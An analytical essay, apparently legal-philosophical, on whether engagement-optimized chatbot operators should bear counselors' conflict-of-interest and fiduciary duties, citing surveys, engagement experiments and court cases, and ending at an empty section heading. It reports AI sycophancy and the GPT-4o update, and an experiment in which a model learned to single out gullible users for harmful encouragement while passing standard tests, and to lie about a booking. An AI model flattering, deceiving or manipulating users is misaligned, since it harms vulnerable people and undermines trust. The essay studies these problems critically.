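# Should engagement-optimized AI assistants be bound by counselors' conflict-of-interest rules?

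## The assistants, the three professions and the question

Conflict-of-interest rules bind therapists, financial advisers and clergy who counsel. Someone has a conflict of interest when they must judge on another person's behalf and have an interest of their own that tends to bias that judgment, whether or not harm follows. People now confide many of the same things to AI chatbots as to these professionals, and the companies that run the chatbots may earn more when users talk longer and return more often. Philosophers, lawyers and legislators have begun to ask whether the professions' rules should bind those companies too.

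Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot every night about her marriage and tells it things she has told nobody else. The operator, the company that provides the chatbot and controls how it behaves, logs each visit, and its product team has a target for how many users return each day. One night she asks whether she should see a couples counselor instead. A good answer might well end the nightly visits. This is awkward even if nobody wishes her harm, because the company wants her back and also controls what sort of answer she gets. A therapist who charges by the session has a similar interest in her return, which therapists' codes address by requiring them to end treatment that no longer helps.

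### Three kinds of chatbot

General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini take questions and tasks on any subject. They run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to continue text plausibly. Developers did not originally design these models for emotional support, as *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) points out, but people use them to cope with distress.

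A companion chatbot can sustain a human-like social or emotional relationship over many conversations. The best-known examples are Replika, which offers each user a single persona, and Character.AI, which offers many. A mental health chatbot, such as Woebot or Therabot, is one that its operator presents as a provider of therapy or similar help, or that users reasonably take for one.

These kinds of assistant overlap. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, by Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, describes a Character.AI persona named Therapist that claimed to be a licensed counselor. It had held 40.1 million conversations, and a small disclaimer told users to treat everything it said as fiction. People also use general assistants as companions. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company restored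 it for paying users, according to Claypool's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Public Citizen. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 43.3% of the conversations in which participants treated ChatGPT as a companion were role-play, and 24.3% were about mental health.

Sometimes the label is a business decision. Claypool cites a Harvard case study in which Replika's internal research showed that heavy users tended to be struggling with illness, trauma, divorce or the loss of a job. Executives considered turning the product into a mental health app but decided against it, which did not change who the heavy users were. The founder, Eugenia Kuyda, spoke of "health and PR risks of catering to people on the edge."

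An assistant's design still affects how it responds to a distressed user. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) estimated that when users disclosed inner distress, OpenAI's general model GPT-4.1 was more likely to offer practical support than Character.AI (by 25 percentage points) or Replika (by 30). Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. These keep a conversation going, but good listeners ask them too, so the pattern alone doesn't prove a commercial motive.

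### How many people confide in them

Survey estimates for American adults differ by a factor of nearly three, largely because the surveys measure different things. In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). A May survey for the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found 27% of adult internet users. But it counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including entertainment, which two-thirds of the group reported, so Pew's 10% is the better guide to how many adults confide in chatbots.

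The larger survey is more useful for what these users report. Of them, 39% had told a chatbot things they would not tell other people, 31% considered it a friend, and 27% felt that it sometimes wanted to keep them talking. About 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months, compared with 8% who had used Character.AI, so a rule that covered only companion apps would probably miss most of the conversations in which users confide.

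Young people are more likely to turn to chatbots for emotional support. One in five US adults under 30 does so, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought a chatbot's help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The share was 13.1% a year earlier, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Nearly two-thirds of these users had told nobody, according to KPRC Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026). Abroad, Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion, Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. The companion users were lonelier than the rest, but the survey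 could not show whether loneliness led them to the chatbot or the chatbot made them lonelier.

Use of assistants for personal matters looks much smaller when measured by conversations than by people. OpenAI's 2025 study put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of ChatGPT use, a share its researchers called "fairly small," according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. At the rate in the title of United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, that is still more than 47 million messages a day.

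Anthropic, which makes Claude, used a broader category in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). It used an automated classifier on a sample of a million conversations from March and April and found that roughly 6% asked what the user should do in their own life. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Spirituality had its own category. People ask a single assistant questions they might otherwise take to a therapist, a financial adviser or a priest.

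### Feedback, engagement metrics and income

A chatbot gets much of its manner from training on human feedback. The language model first learns to predict text. The developer then has people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to give responses that the reward model scores highly. If the raters tend to prefer agreement, this training makes the chatbot more agreeable, even if no one writes a rule telling it to be.

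The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Lange (2026) holds in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that sycophancy arises wherever developers use this method, whatever their revenue model, so even a charity's chatbot could be sycophantic.

Developers can change what the feedback rewards. Anthropic found sycophantic behavior in 9% of guidance conversations but in 25% of those about relationships. So it had Claude write pairs of responses to invented relationship scenarios and a separate copy of Claude, rather than a human rater, grade them against the company's written principles. The next model was sycophantic half as often on relationship questions. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the drop came from the new training data, since many things change between models.

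An engagement metric is a number that the operator computes from its usage logs, such as minutes per session, days active in a month, or retention, which is the share of new users who are still using the chatbot after a set period. Engagement optimization means training, selecting or configuring a chatbot to raise such numbers. Selection can raise them even if no version is trained on engagement data. Suppose an operator randomly gives version A to half its users and version B to the other half, finds that 42% of the first group and 44% of the second return the next week, and releases B. After a dozen such rounds, the operator has a chatbot that is good at bringing people back, but may never have looked into why.

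Lange distinguishes engagement metrics from signals of benefit to the user and from satisfaction ratings, which are an imperfect proxy for benefit. The woman in the example might give the highest rating to a conversation that leaves her marriage worse off.

How much each of these numbers matters to an operator depends on how the operator earns money. Subscriptions bring in money only while users renew, so an operator that sells them cares about retention. It has less reason to want long sessions, because the fee is usually flat and every reply adds to its computing costs. An operator that sells advertising benefits from more conversations, since each one is another place to put an ad. Companion apps also sell in-app extras, such as additional messages or outfits for a character, so users' attachment itself brings in money.

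OpenAI uses the first two. It shows ads to users on its Free and Go plans but not on its more expensive plans, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*. It chooses ads based on the current conversation and, where the user's settings allow, their wider use of ChatGPT. By the end of August 2026, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Companion apps are a small business by comparison. Claypool cites a projection of just over $120 million in 2025 for 337 of them combined. Axios reported in *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) that the share of work-related messages on consumer ChatGPT fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025, and that the shift to personal use could help the ad business.

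Claypool, an advocate, argues that operators have an incentive to maximize the number of users, the time they spend and the sensitive information they divulge. This argument about incentives does not establish what any particular company trains for, and OpenAI denies part of the charge: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." But a company could truthfully say this and still optimize for return visits. Users cannot check because, as Lange notes, they cannot see the training data or the evaluations.

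### Where the professions' rules come from

Therapists, here meaning psychologists, counselors and social workers, take their rules from professional associations. Iftikhar and colleagues (2025) worked from the American Psychological Association's 2017 code, the American Counseling Association's 2014 code and the National Association of Social Workers' 2021 code, and describe such codes as largely similar. The psychologists' code has general principles, which are aspirations, and ethical standards, which are specific and enforceable. An association by itself can do little more than expel a member. State licensing boards have more power because they decide who may practice and can take a license away. Many states write an association's code, or something close to it, into their licensing rules.

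The federal Investment Advisers Act of 1940 governs investment advisers. The US Supreme Court has read it as making them fiduciaries, people or firms in a position of trust who must by law put another's interests before their own. Brokers, who carry out trades and often earn commissions on them, fall under a different standard, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest. Since 2020 it has required them to act in a retail customer's best interest when making a recommendation. The commission can bring cases against both groups, and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, can fine its members or bar them from the industry. Of the three professions, finance is the closest comparison for a chatbot company because its duties bind firms as well as individuals.

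Clergy face the weakest outside enforcement. A minister's duties come from the denomination's code and discipline, and pastoral counselors may also belong to an association with its own code. Most states let clergy counsel within their ministry without a license, so usually no licensing board can hear a complaint. American courts have generally declined to recognize clergy malpractice claims, partly because judges would have to decide what competent religious counsel is. A denomination may choose to remove a minister from office.

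AI operators are most like the clergy in that they write their own principles and police themselves, except where recent state chatbot laws apply.

### Loyalty and care

The duty of loyalty forbids putting one's own interests or a third party's ahead of the other person's. The duty of care requires acting with reasonable skill and caution. An adviser who puts a retiree's savings into an unsuitable fund because he never read the prospectus, and who earns nothing extra by it, has breached the duty of care but not the duty of loyalty. Lange's example of disloyalty is a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she profits. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because the wrong is in the basis for her decision.

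A study by Iftikhar and colleagues illustrates how much a duty of care can cover on its own. Over 18 months, seven trained peer counselors held 110 sessions with language models prompted to follow cognitive behavioral therapy, and three licensed psychologists reviewed 27 simulated sessions. The researchers identified 15 ethical violations under five themes: poor grasp of the person's context, poor collaboration, deceptive empathy, discrimination and bad handling of crises. All of these serious failings could occur in a chatbot whose operator had no financial interest, so evidence of this kind supports a duty of care but does not show that anyone was disloyal.

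The same reply can be a failure of care or of loyalty. Suppose the chatbot tells the woman, on her word alone, that her husband is manipulating her. If the training happened to reward agreement and the operator didn't check for this, the operator failed in care, which Lange says includes a duty to investigate. If the operator knew about the fault and left it because fixing it would reduce return visits, the operator failed in loyalty. The remedies differ as well. Testing and retraining can correct carelessness, but the company still has the same interest in engagement and the same control over the next version.

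### The argument in four premises

The case for holding chatbot operators to the professions' rules needs four things to be true:

1. Engagement targets give operators a conflict of interest in what their chatbots tell users.
2. Some users stand in a relationship of trust with the operator, of the kind that gives rise to a duty of loyalty.
3. The professional duties can be restated so that they make sense for software and for companies.
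4. Law can enforce the restated duties.

Each can fail separately. A video streaming service wants its subscribers to keep watching, and may well recommend shows for that reason, but few people think it owes them loyalty. The conflict matters only where users have the right kind of trust, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Lange argues that even a general assistant qualifies once someone has used it for months and entrusted it with personal context. Yet 53% of the companion users in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey did not regard their chatbot as a friend, and only 31% had at least a lot of trust that their conversations were private. The premise is therefore limited to some users.

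Restating the duties for AI assistants is harder than it may look, because much of the professional system depends on a person having a license to lose. Lange defends a narrow version of this approach but acknowledges that critics of earlier proposals to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries raised three problems: the conflict is built into the business, enforcement at that scale is doubtful, and the fiduciary label might displace stronger regulation. If the conflict and the trust are both real but no law covers the operator, the woman who talks to a chatbot every night is in roughly the same position as a parishioner now, with a fair complaint that she can take only to the institution itself.

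## Whether engagement targets are a conflict of interest

The first premise is that operators with engagement targets have a conflict of interest. A conflict of interest has three parts. Someone has a primary duty to judge on another person's behalf. They also have a secondary interest, meaning something they stand to gain or lose outside that duty. And the secondary interest tends to bias their judgment. Enough people in the same position would decide differently because of it that the person relying on them has reason to worry. The secondary interest can be respectable, such as wanting to pay the rent.

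A teacher who marks his own son's exam has a conflict of interest before he reads the first answer. He may still give the exam the mark it deserves, in which case he has a conflict but no bias. A colleague with no child at the school may favor neat handwriting, which is a bias without a conflict, and anyone can add up the marks wrongly, which is simply an error. A conflict also doesn't have to cause harm. If the father gives his son five marks too many and the boy would have passed anyway, perhaps nobody is worse off. Schools still don't let the father mark the exam, because neither they nor he can tell from a single mark whether his judgment was sound.

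Therapists' codes rest on the same idea. Standard 3.06 of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017), excerpted by the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP, 2020), requires psychologists to refrain from taking on a professional role when financial or other interests "could reasonably be expected to" impair their objectivity, competence or effectiveness, or expose the client to harm or exploitation. Standard 1.06 of the National Association of Social Workers' code requires social workers to be alert to and avoid conflicts that interfere with professional discretion and impartial judgment. The psychologists' standard can apply before a client is harmed, but only if the interest could reasonably be expected to cause impairment or harm. For example, a therapist whose pension fund owns a few shares in a drug company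 has a financial interest in what her clients take, but nobody could reasonably expect it to change her advice.

A chatbot operator clearly has a secondary interest, since return visits bring in money. Whether it also has a primary duty, which a streaming service lacks, depends on the relationship of trust in the second premise. The remaining part of the definition is whether the operator's interest tends to change what the chatbot tells people, and facts about how companies build chatbots can settle that.

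### The therapist who charges by the session

A therapist who charges by the session earns more when clients come back. If that is a conflict of interest, then nearly every professional who charges a fee has one, and chatbot operators do not seem to be a special case.

An engagement target is a conflict of interest, but the professions accept conflicts of this kind. Every way of paying a therapist distorts her incentives. A salary rewards doing less, and a fixed price for a course of treatment rewards finishing early. Because she can't get rid of her financial interest, the professional codes restrict how she may act on it. The operator of an AI assistant may still be at fault, but a critic has to show that the operator's interest affects the assistant's advice more than the therapist's fee affects hers.

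Lange argues that the interest is at least harder to separate from the advice for a commercial chatbot than for a financial adviser on commission, because the chatbot's engagement metric is closely coupled to its training target. This understates how much commissions can bias advice, but the two cases do differ. An adviser on commission knows what a suitable fund looks like. She can ask herself what she would recommend to her own mother, and a salaried colleague can check her answer. If training has rewarded a model for return visits, there is no earlier, disinterested opinion to go back to. An operator that kept a version without that reward could compare the two, but users can't.

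An operator can also learn what keeps people coming back far faster than a therapist can. A therapist with 25 clients who loses two can only guess why. Over a career she may drift toward whatever keeps clients returning, but slowly and erratically. An operator that splits a million users into two groups can detect a difference of half a percentage point in the return rate. A therapist also has limited hours to sell, so if she has a waiting list, she loses very little income when a client recovers. A chatbot has no waiting list, so its operator loses whatever a departing user would have brought in.

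The therapist's position is worse in one respect, because a single client may be worth thousands of dollars a year to her, while few users are worth that much to an operator. But the operator almost always makes decisions about how the chatbot will treat all its users at once, so the small sums add up.

### What an operator gets by following each metric

Lange sorts the metrics an operator might optimize into three kinds. Signals that track benefit to the user create no conflict, because loyalty requires the operator to optimize for them. Satisfaction measures, such as ratings, track benefit imperfectly, and relying on them is at first a failure of competence, which falls under the duty of care. It can become disloyalty if the operator knows that a measure fails to track benefit and leaves it uncorrected because fixing it would reduce engagement. Metrics tied to retention or revenue create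 a true conflict of interest, because they tie the operator's design decisions to its own interests.

A hypothetical example shows how far engagement and users' interests can diverge. An operator tests two versions of a chatbot on 1,000 users each. In both groups, 900 people bring everyday questions and 100 are going through a bad time. Version A answers and, when appropriate, suggests a friend, a doctor or a counselor. Version B treats the everyday users the same way, but it agrees more with the troubled ones and ends every reply to them with a question.

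With either version, the 900 everyday users spend 10 minutes a session, 450 return the next week, and 540 tell an independent interviewer a month later that the chatbot left them better off. With version A, the troubled users spend 20 minutes a session, 40 return the next week, and 55 say a month later that it left them better off. With version B, they spend 40 minutes a session, 70 return, and 30 say they are better off.

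| Measure, all users | Version A | Version B | An operator following it releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average session | 11 minutes | 13 minutes | B |
| Return the next week | 49% | 52% | B |
| Better off a month later | 59.5% | 57% | A |

Version B does better in the first two rows only because of the 100 troubled users, but 25 fewer of them end up better off than with the other version. The product team sees only that retention is three percentage points higher.

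Suppose version B's manner also irritates the everyday users, so that 414 of them return instead of 450. B's return rate drops to 48.4%, so an operator that chooses by return rate releases version A, while one that chooses by session length still releases B. The first operator has released the better version, but only because the irritated majority affected the return rate more than the troubled minority did. If the everyday users had been more patient, the same operator would have released B. So one good decision doesn't show that the operator has no conflict of interest, just as one fair mark doesn't show that the father has none.

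An operator could also end up optimizing for engagement because it is easier to measure, without anyone having decided to put revenue first. The measures in the first two rows come from usage logs within about a week, while the third takes a month and many interviews.

### Experiments that rewarded engagement

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by the company's researchers on making users talk longer. They started from GPT-J, a small open language model, and trained it further on novels, because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. They then trained a reward model on the app's logs to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. In most of the tests, without changing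 the chatbot itself, they had it draft four replies at each turn and showed the user the one with the highest score.

Adding a reward model lengthened conversations by up to 70% compared with the same chatbot without one. The researchers also followed new users for 30 days to compare three things the reward model could predict.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
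|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding replies that kept people talking lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. Time spent and return visits are therefore different targets, and an operator can do well on return visits while barely changing how much time people spend.

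The Chai team also tried optimizing for satisfaction. A reward model that predicted a top rating of four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, with a margin of error twice that size. Since 84% of the ratings were already four stars, this may only show that the ratings carried little information. The published paper still has an "X" in place of several numbers, so its finer comparisons deserve some caution, though the main effects are too large for that to matter much. The paper did not measure whether anyone was better off for the longer conversations.

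Meta has since worked along similar lines on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team set out to raise two measures it calls breadth and depth. Breadth is how regularly a user engages with the characters over the test week. Depth is the total engagement among people who engaged at all.

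The team could not directly calculate how a change to the model would affect whether users returned, so it used stand-ins that it could compute for every reply. The main one was a reward model that predicted which of two replies trained annotators would rank as more engaging. Smaller models, trained on user behavior, predicted whether someone would write back within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and the team used these to help choose training examples. The team then gave each new version to a random group of users, typically a tenth of the traffic, and compared it with the existing version for seven days.

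Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The paper states that the models "are optimized directly for product engagement metrics," so nobody has to infer the target from the chatbots' behavior.

Version 12 was the exception. The team had pushed it hard toward replies that the reward model scored highly, and depth fell by 2.9%. The reward model no longer predicted engagement well, so the team limited how far it pushed later versions. This was careful engineering aimed at the engagement target. The team assessed its models on steerability, safety and engagement, but not on whether users were better off, although the paper names well-being among the purposes of these conversations.

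Neither company's experiment shows what happens to the advice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested that directly, with simulated users, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In one setting, the user confided a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that supported it. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging such users and even giving them practical advice.

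The researchers then let only 2% of the simulated users reward this sort of reply. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their background information and encouraged them, while still giving the other 98% proper advice. The background information often included signs that these users were gullible or over-dependent, but the result held without such signs. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the difference.

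Attempts to prevent the problem only partly worked. Mixing in safety data did little in this setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. In another setting, a chatbot had learned to lie about having made a booking. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of wanting the booking.

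The researchers decided which simulated users would approve of bad advice, so the experiment can't show how many real people would. It does show that a small group of such users is enough to cause the problem, and that an operator who looks only at averages could easily miss it. The experiment also rewarded approval rather than return visits, so in Lange's scheme this is a problem of care until the operator learns of it and leaves it in place.

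### The GPT-4o update and internal targets

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. It began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

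OpenAI had made several changes at once, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had said more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, users in the A/B test liked the new version, and the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call."

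Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their news article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that by April 2025, the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team. Four employees told them that users of the winning version of ChatGPT, which the company called HH, were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going.

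OpenAI trained the model partly on approval ratings and, if the employees are right, released it partly because of return visits. Letting return visits influence the release is a conflict of interest in Lange's sense. This doesn't mean that anyone knowingly put engagement ahead of users. A company without a test for sycophancy can make this mistake in good faith, and OpenAI reversed it quickly once its most vocal users complained.

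The version OpenAI went back to, from late March, was also among those that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. That reason had nothing to do with engagement, but the decision left the flattery in place. GPT-5, a less validating model, replaced it in August.

In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. The announcement linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. The goal puts a figure on the secondary interest, and Turley blamed the safer model in the same announcement. This doesn't prove that OpenAI changed the model's replies to reach the goal, because a company can also gain users in ways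 that don't affect its advice, such as better search or a lower price.

The evidence about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is more direct. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that, according to two people, Musk championed a metric called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting. They also obtained and verified the instructions for the companion characters of xAI's chatbot Grok. The instructions told one character to be possessive and extremely jealous, and another to "toss in a fun question or a random story to spark things up" when a conversation flagged. xAI did not respond to the reporters' questions. Such instructions require no training run or statistics, and they apply to lonely and bored users alike.

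### Subscriptions, denials and flattery without a motive

Flat subscription fees, however, give an operator a reason to keep sessions short. OpenAI's limits on voice conversation are consistent with this. According to its September 9 release notes (OpenAI, 2026), Go and Plus subscribers get up to three hours a day, subscribers to the $100 Pro plan get up to 15, and only the $200 plan has no limit. An operator that simply wanted as many minutes as possible would be unlikely to set these limits.

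Still, three hours a day is a lot of conversation, and users who want more can pay for it. On plans with advertising, longer conversations also recover some of their cost. Computing costs give an operator little reason to discourage return visits. Like a gym, a chatbot operator might profit most from members who pay but don't show up, but only for the month or two before they cancel. The objection therefore applies well to session-length targets but poorly to retention targets.

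OpenAI's denials have the same limit. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success and states that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, which would make little sense if it wanted to maximize time spent. But the same post confirms that OpenAI tracks daily, weekly and monthly return visits and treats them as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. Chai's results show that this is a substantial exception.

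A flattering reply doesn't prove a commercial motive either. Lange points out that training on human ratings can produce sycophancy whatever the business model, and Williams and colleagues note that it remains unclear how much sycophancy comes from that training and how much from the text that models learn from beforehand. A psychiatry editorial, *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), blames engagement incentives for chatbots' dangerous advice and cites the experiment by Williams and colleagues as evidence that chatbots manipulate people to promote engagement. But that experiment rewarded approval and involved no real users. The editorial may be right about particular companies, but it offers no new data, and bad replies alone can't establish an operator's motive.

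OpenAI has a better defense: its interests align with its users' because people who get real help come back and subscribe. This is true for much of what people do with a chatbot. A programmer who returns every day to an assistant that fixes her code is getting what she wants, and the return rate is a fair measure of that. But the return rate is not a fair measure when success means that the person no longer needs to come back, as with help for a phobia or trouble in a marriage.

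Lange holds that engagement and welfare often diverge in commercial assistants because the engagement metric is also the optimization target. This doesn't quite follow, because optimizing for engagement makes any gap between the two matter but doesn't show that there is one. Meta's version 12 suggests a better argument for the same conclusion. Its reward model was a decent guide to engagement until the team optimized hard for its score, and then the two diverged. Similarly, the return rate may well be a decent guide to benefit until an operator has selected for it over a dozen rounds.

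No one knows how often this happens on a general assistant. In Anthropic's sample, users asked for personal guidance in only a small share of conversations, and many of those were about careers or money, where coming back for more advice can be sensible. The share of conversations at risk is probably much higher on companion apps. The first premise is therefore strongest for companion chatbots whose makers set out to raise engagement, as Meta, Chai and xAI did. For general assistants, it applies only to the minority of conversations in which the best answer would lead to one fewer visit.

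## When giving advice creates a duty of loyalty

The second premise is that operators owe some of their users a duty of loyalty. Most people who give advice have no such duty. A neighbor who recommends his cousin's garage may be biased, and his advice may turn out badly, but no court will treat the neighbor as a fiduciary.

People become fiduciaries either by belonging to a legal category or through the facts of a relationship. Trustees are one such category, so a trustee owes loyalty from the day she accepts the trust, even to a beneficiary she has never met. In a fact-based case, a court examines how two parties dealt with each other and decides that one had taken on a duty to the other. Lange places chatbot operators in the fact-based group because they fit no existing category.

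On that route, courts look for some mix of four elements. Discretion means one party makes choices that affect the other's important interests. Vulnerability means the other party can't easily check those choices or guard against them, and reliance means she depends on them anyway. These three are common even in relationships that aren't fiduciary. An employer has discretion over a worker's pay and hours, and the worker may be both vulnerable and reliant, yet the employer is not her fiduciary. On Lange's account, the fourth element, an undertaking, makes the difference. An undertaking is an express or implied commitment to act in another's interest, on which that person reasonably relies.

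Being trusted does not create a duty of loyalty without an undertaking to be loyal. The UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025) concerned commissions that lenders had paid to the car dealers who arranged their customers' loans. The court asked whether the dealers had undertaken to be loyal to the buyers and found that they were salesmen acting in their own interests, according to One Essex Court, the barristers' chambers whose members represented the winning lender. Customers' trust did not make a dealer a fiduciary, and even telling them he would recommend the best finance available did not make him one.

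### Therapists and investment advisers

Therapists as a category count as fiduciaries, but a license alone doesn't make a psychologist the fiduciary of everyone she talks to. If the man beside her on a plane describes his insomnia, she doesn't owe him a fiduciary's loyalty. That duty begins when she takes someone on as a patient. In *Does your therapy bot really care about you?*, the ethicist Novakovic (2025) traces the duty to the psychologist's specialized knowledge and authority over a patient who is vulnerable and trusts her. In Australia, a psychologist who breaches it is accountable to the Psychology Board.

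Investment advisers qualify under the Investment Advisers Act, which covers people whose business is advising others for pay, whether directly or in print. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963) concerned a monthly newsletter with about 5,000 subscribers, who paid $18 a year. Six times in 1960, without telling subscribers, its publisher bought shares shortly before recommending them as a long-term investment, then sold them at a profit when the price rose a few days later.

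The commission asked for an order requiring the publisher to disclose such trades. The lower courts refused because the commission had not shown that the publisher meant to hurt its subscribers or that they had lost money. The Supreme Court reversed and held that the commission did not have to prove either, even if the publisher honestly believed its recommendations were sound. It said Congress had recognized the "delicate fiduciary nature" of an adviser's relationship with clients and wanted to eliminate conflicts of interest or at least expose them.

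The court relied on a study the commission had made before the act, in which advisers themselves warned that a financial stake could subconsciously influence advice. The study made an exception for the adviser's fee, much as the professions accept a therapist's charge for each session. A chatbot subscription looks like such a fee, but advertising income does not, because it comes from someone other than the person who receives the advice.

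The newsletter's subscribers had never met its publisher, and each paid it very little, so an operator can't argue that loyalty always requires personal contact or a large fee. But the duty in this case came from a securities statute, which the court later narrowed in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). It held that the statute does not cover publishers of genuine newsletters that give every reader the same advice. That exception would be of little use to the operator of a chatbot that tailors investment advice to each user, but the statute does not apply to advice about a marriage.

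### Clergy who counsel

Clergy are the closest comparison when a duty of loyalty depends on the facts of the relationship, since they often counsel people without a license or a fee. Courts have disagreed about what clergy owe the people they counsel.

In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (California Supreme Court, 1988), the parents of 24-year-old Kenneth Nally sued a large Protestant church and four of its pastors after his suicide in 1979. He had talked to several of the pastors about his troubles. After an earlier attempt, he told two of them who visited him in the hospital that he was sorry he had survived, and neither passed this on. But the pastors encouraged him to see doctors and arranged some of the visits, and one pastor took him into his own home. His parents rejected two doctors' suggestions that he enter a psychiatric hospital.

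An appeals court had ruled that nontherapist counselors, religious or secular, must refer suicidal people to someone qualified. California's supreme court unanimously dismissed the parents' case but split five to two on whether such a duty exists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justices Reject ‘Clergy Malpractice’ Claim in Suicide*. The majority said it did not, because the state's courts had imposed a duty to prevent suicide only on hospitals and psychiatrists treating a patient, and extending it might stifle free and religious counseling. The legislature had also exempted clergy from licensing, and the state's many denominations had no common standard of good counseling.

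The two other justices thought the church had owed Nally a minimal duty because it claimed it could treat serious mental illness. Its guide for counselors listed deep depression and schizophrenia among the problems they could handle, and about half the people who sought its counseling came from outside the congregation. These justices still voted to dismiss the case because the pastors had urged Nally to get medical help.

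*Nally* was about whether the pastors had a duty of care. Nally's parents did not accuse the pastors of using him for their own ends. Some courts have been more willing to find a duty when plaintiffs have made that accusation.

Robert and Edna Destefano, the plaintiffs in *Destefano v. Grabrian* (1988), went to a Catholic priest for marriage counseling. They alleged that he told them they could trust him and then began a sexual relationship with Edna. The Colorado Supreme Court, which had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, refused to recognize a claim for clergy malpractice. But it had "no difficulty" in finding that the priest owed Edna a fiduciary duty "created by his undertaking" to counsel her, and it held that both she and Robert could sue for its breach. Religious freedom was not a defense, because no one suggested that the priest's faith called for the affair.

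The New Jersey Supreme Court stated a simpler test in *F.G. v. MacDonell* (1997). An Episcopal rector had counseled a parishioner, F.G., for more than a year and a half. She alleged that he knew she was vulnerable and induced her to begin a sexual relationship with him. The court held that a pastor who accepts a parishioner for counseling also accepts a fiduciary's responsibility. F.G. had to prove that she trusted the rector and sought his counsel, and that he violated her trust.

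The New Jersey judges preferred a claim for breach of trust to one for malpractice because a malpractice claim would have required them to decide what competent religious counsel is.

An ordinary relationship between a minister and a churchgoer usually does not create a duty of loyalty. Courts have looked for "something more," and often found it in a formal counseling relationship, according to Church Law & Tax. Richardson (2023), in *Fiduciaries in Priest's Clothing*, argues that clergy who give religious guidance are fiduciaries only in limited circumstances, and that courts should examine the facts of each relationship rather than reason by analogy to secular counselors. The same caution applies to chatbots, because a program can sound very much like a therapist even though its operator has not taken on any responsibility to the user.

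### Courts that refused

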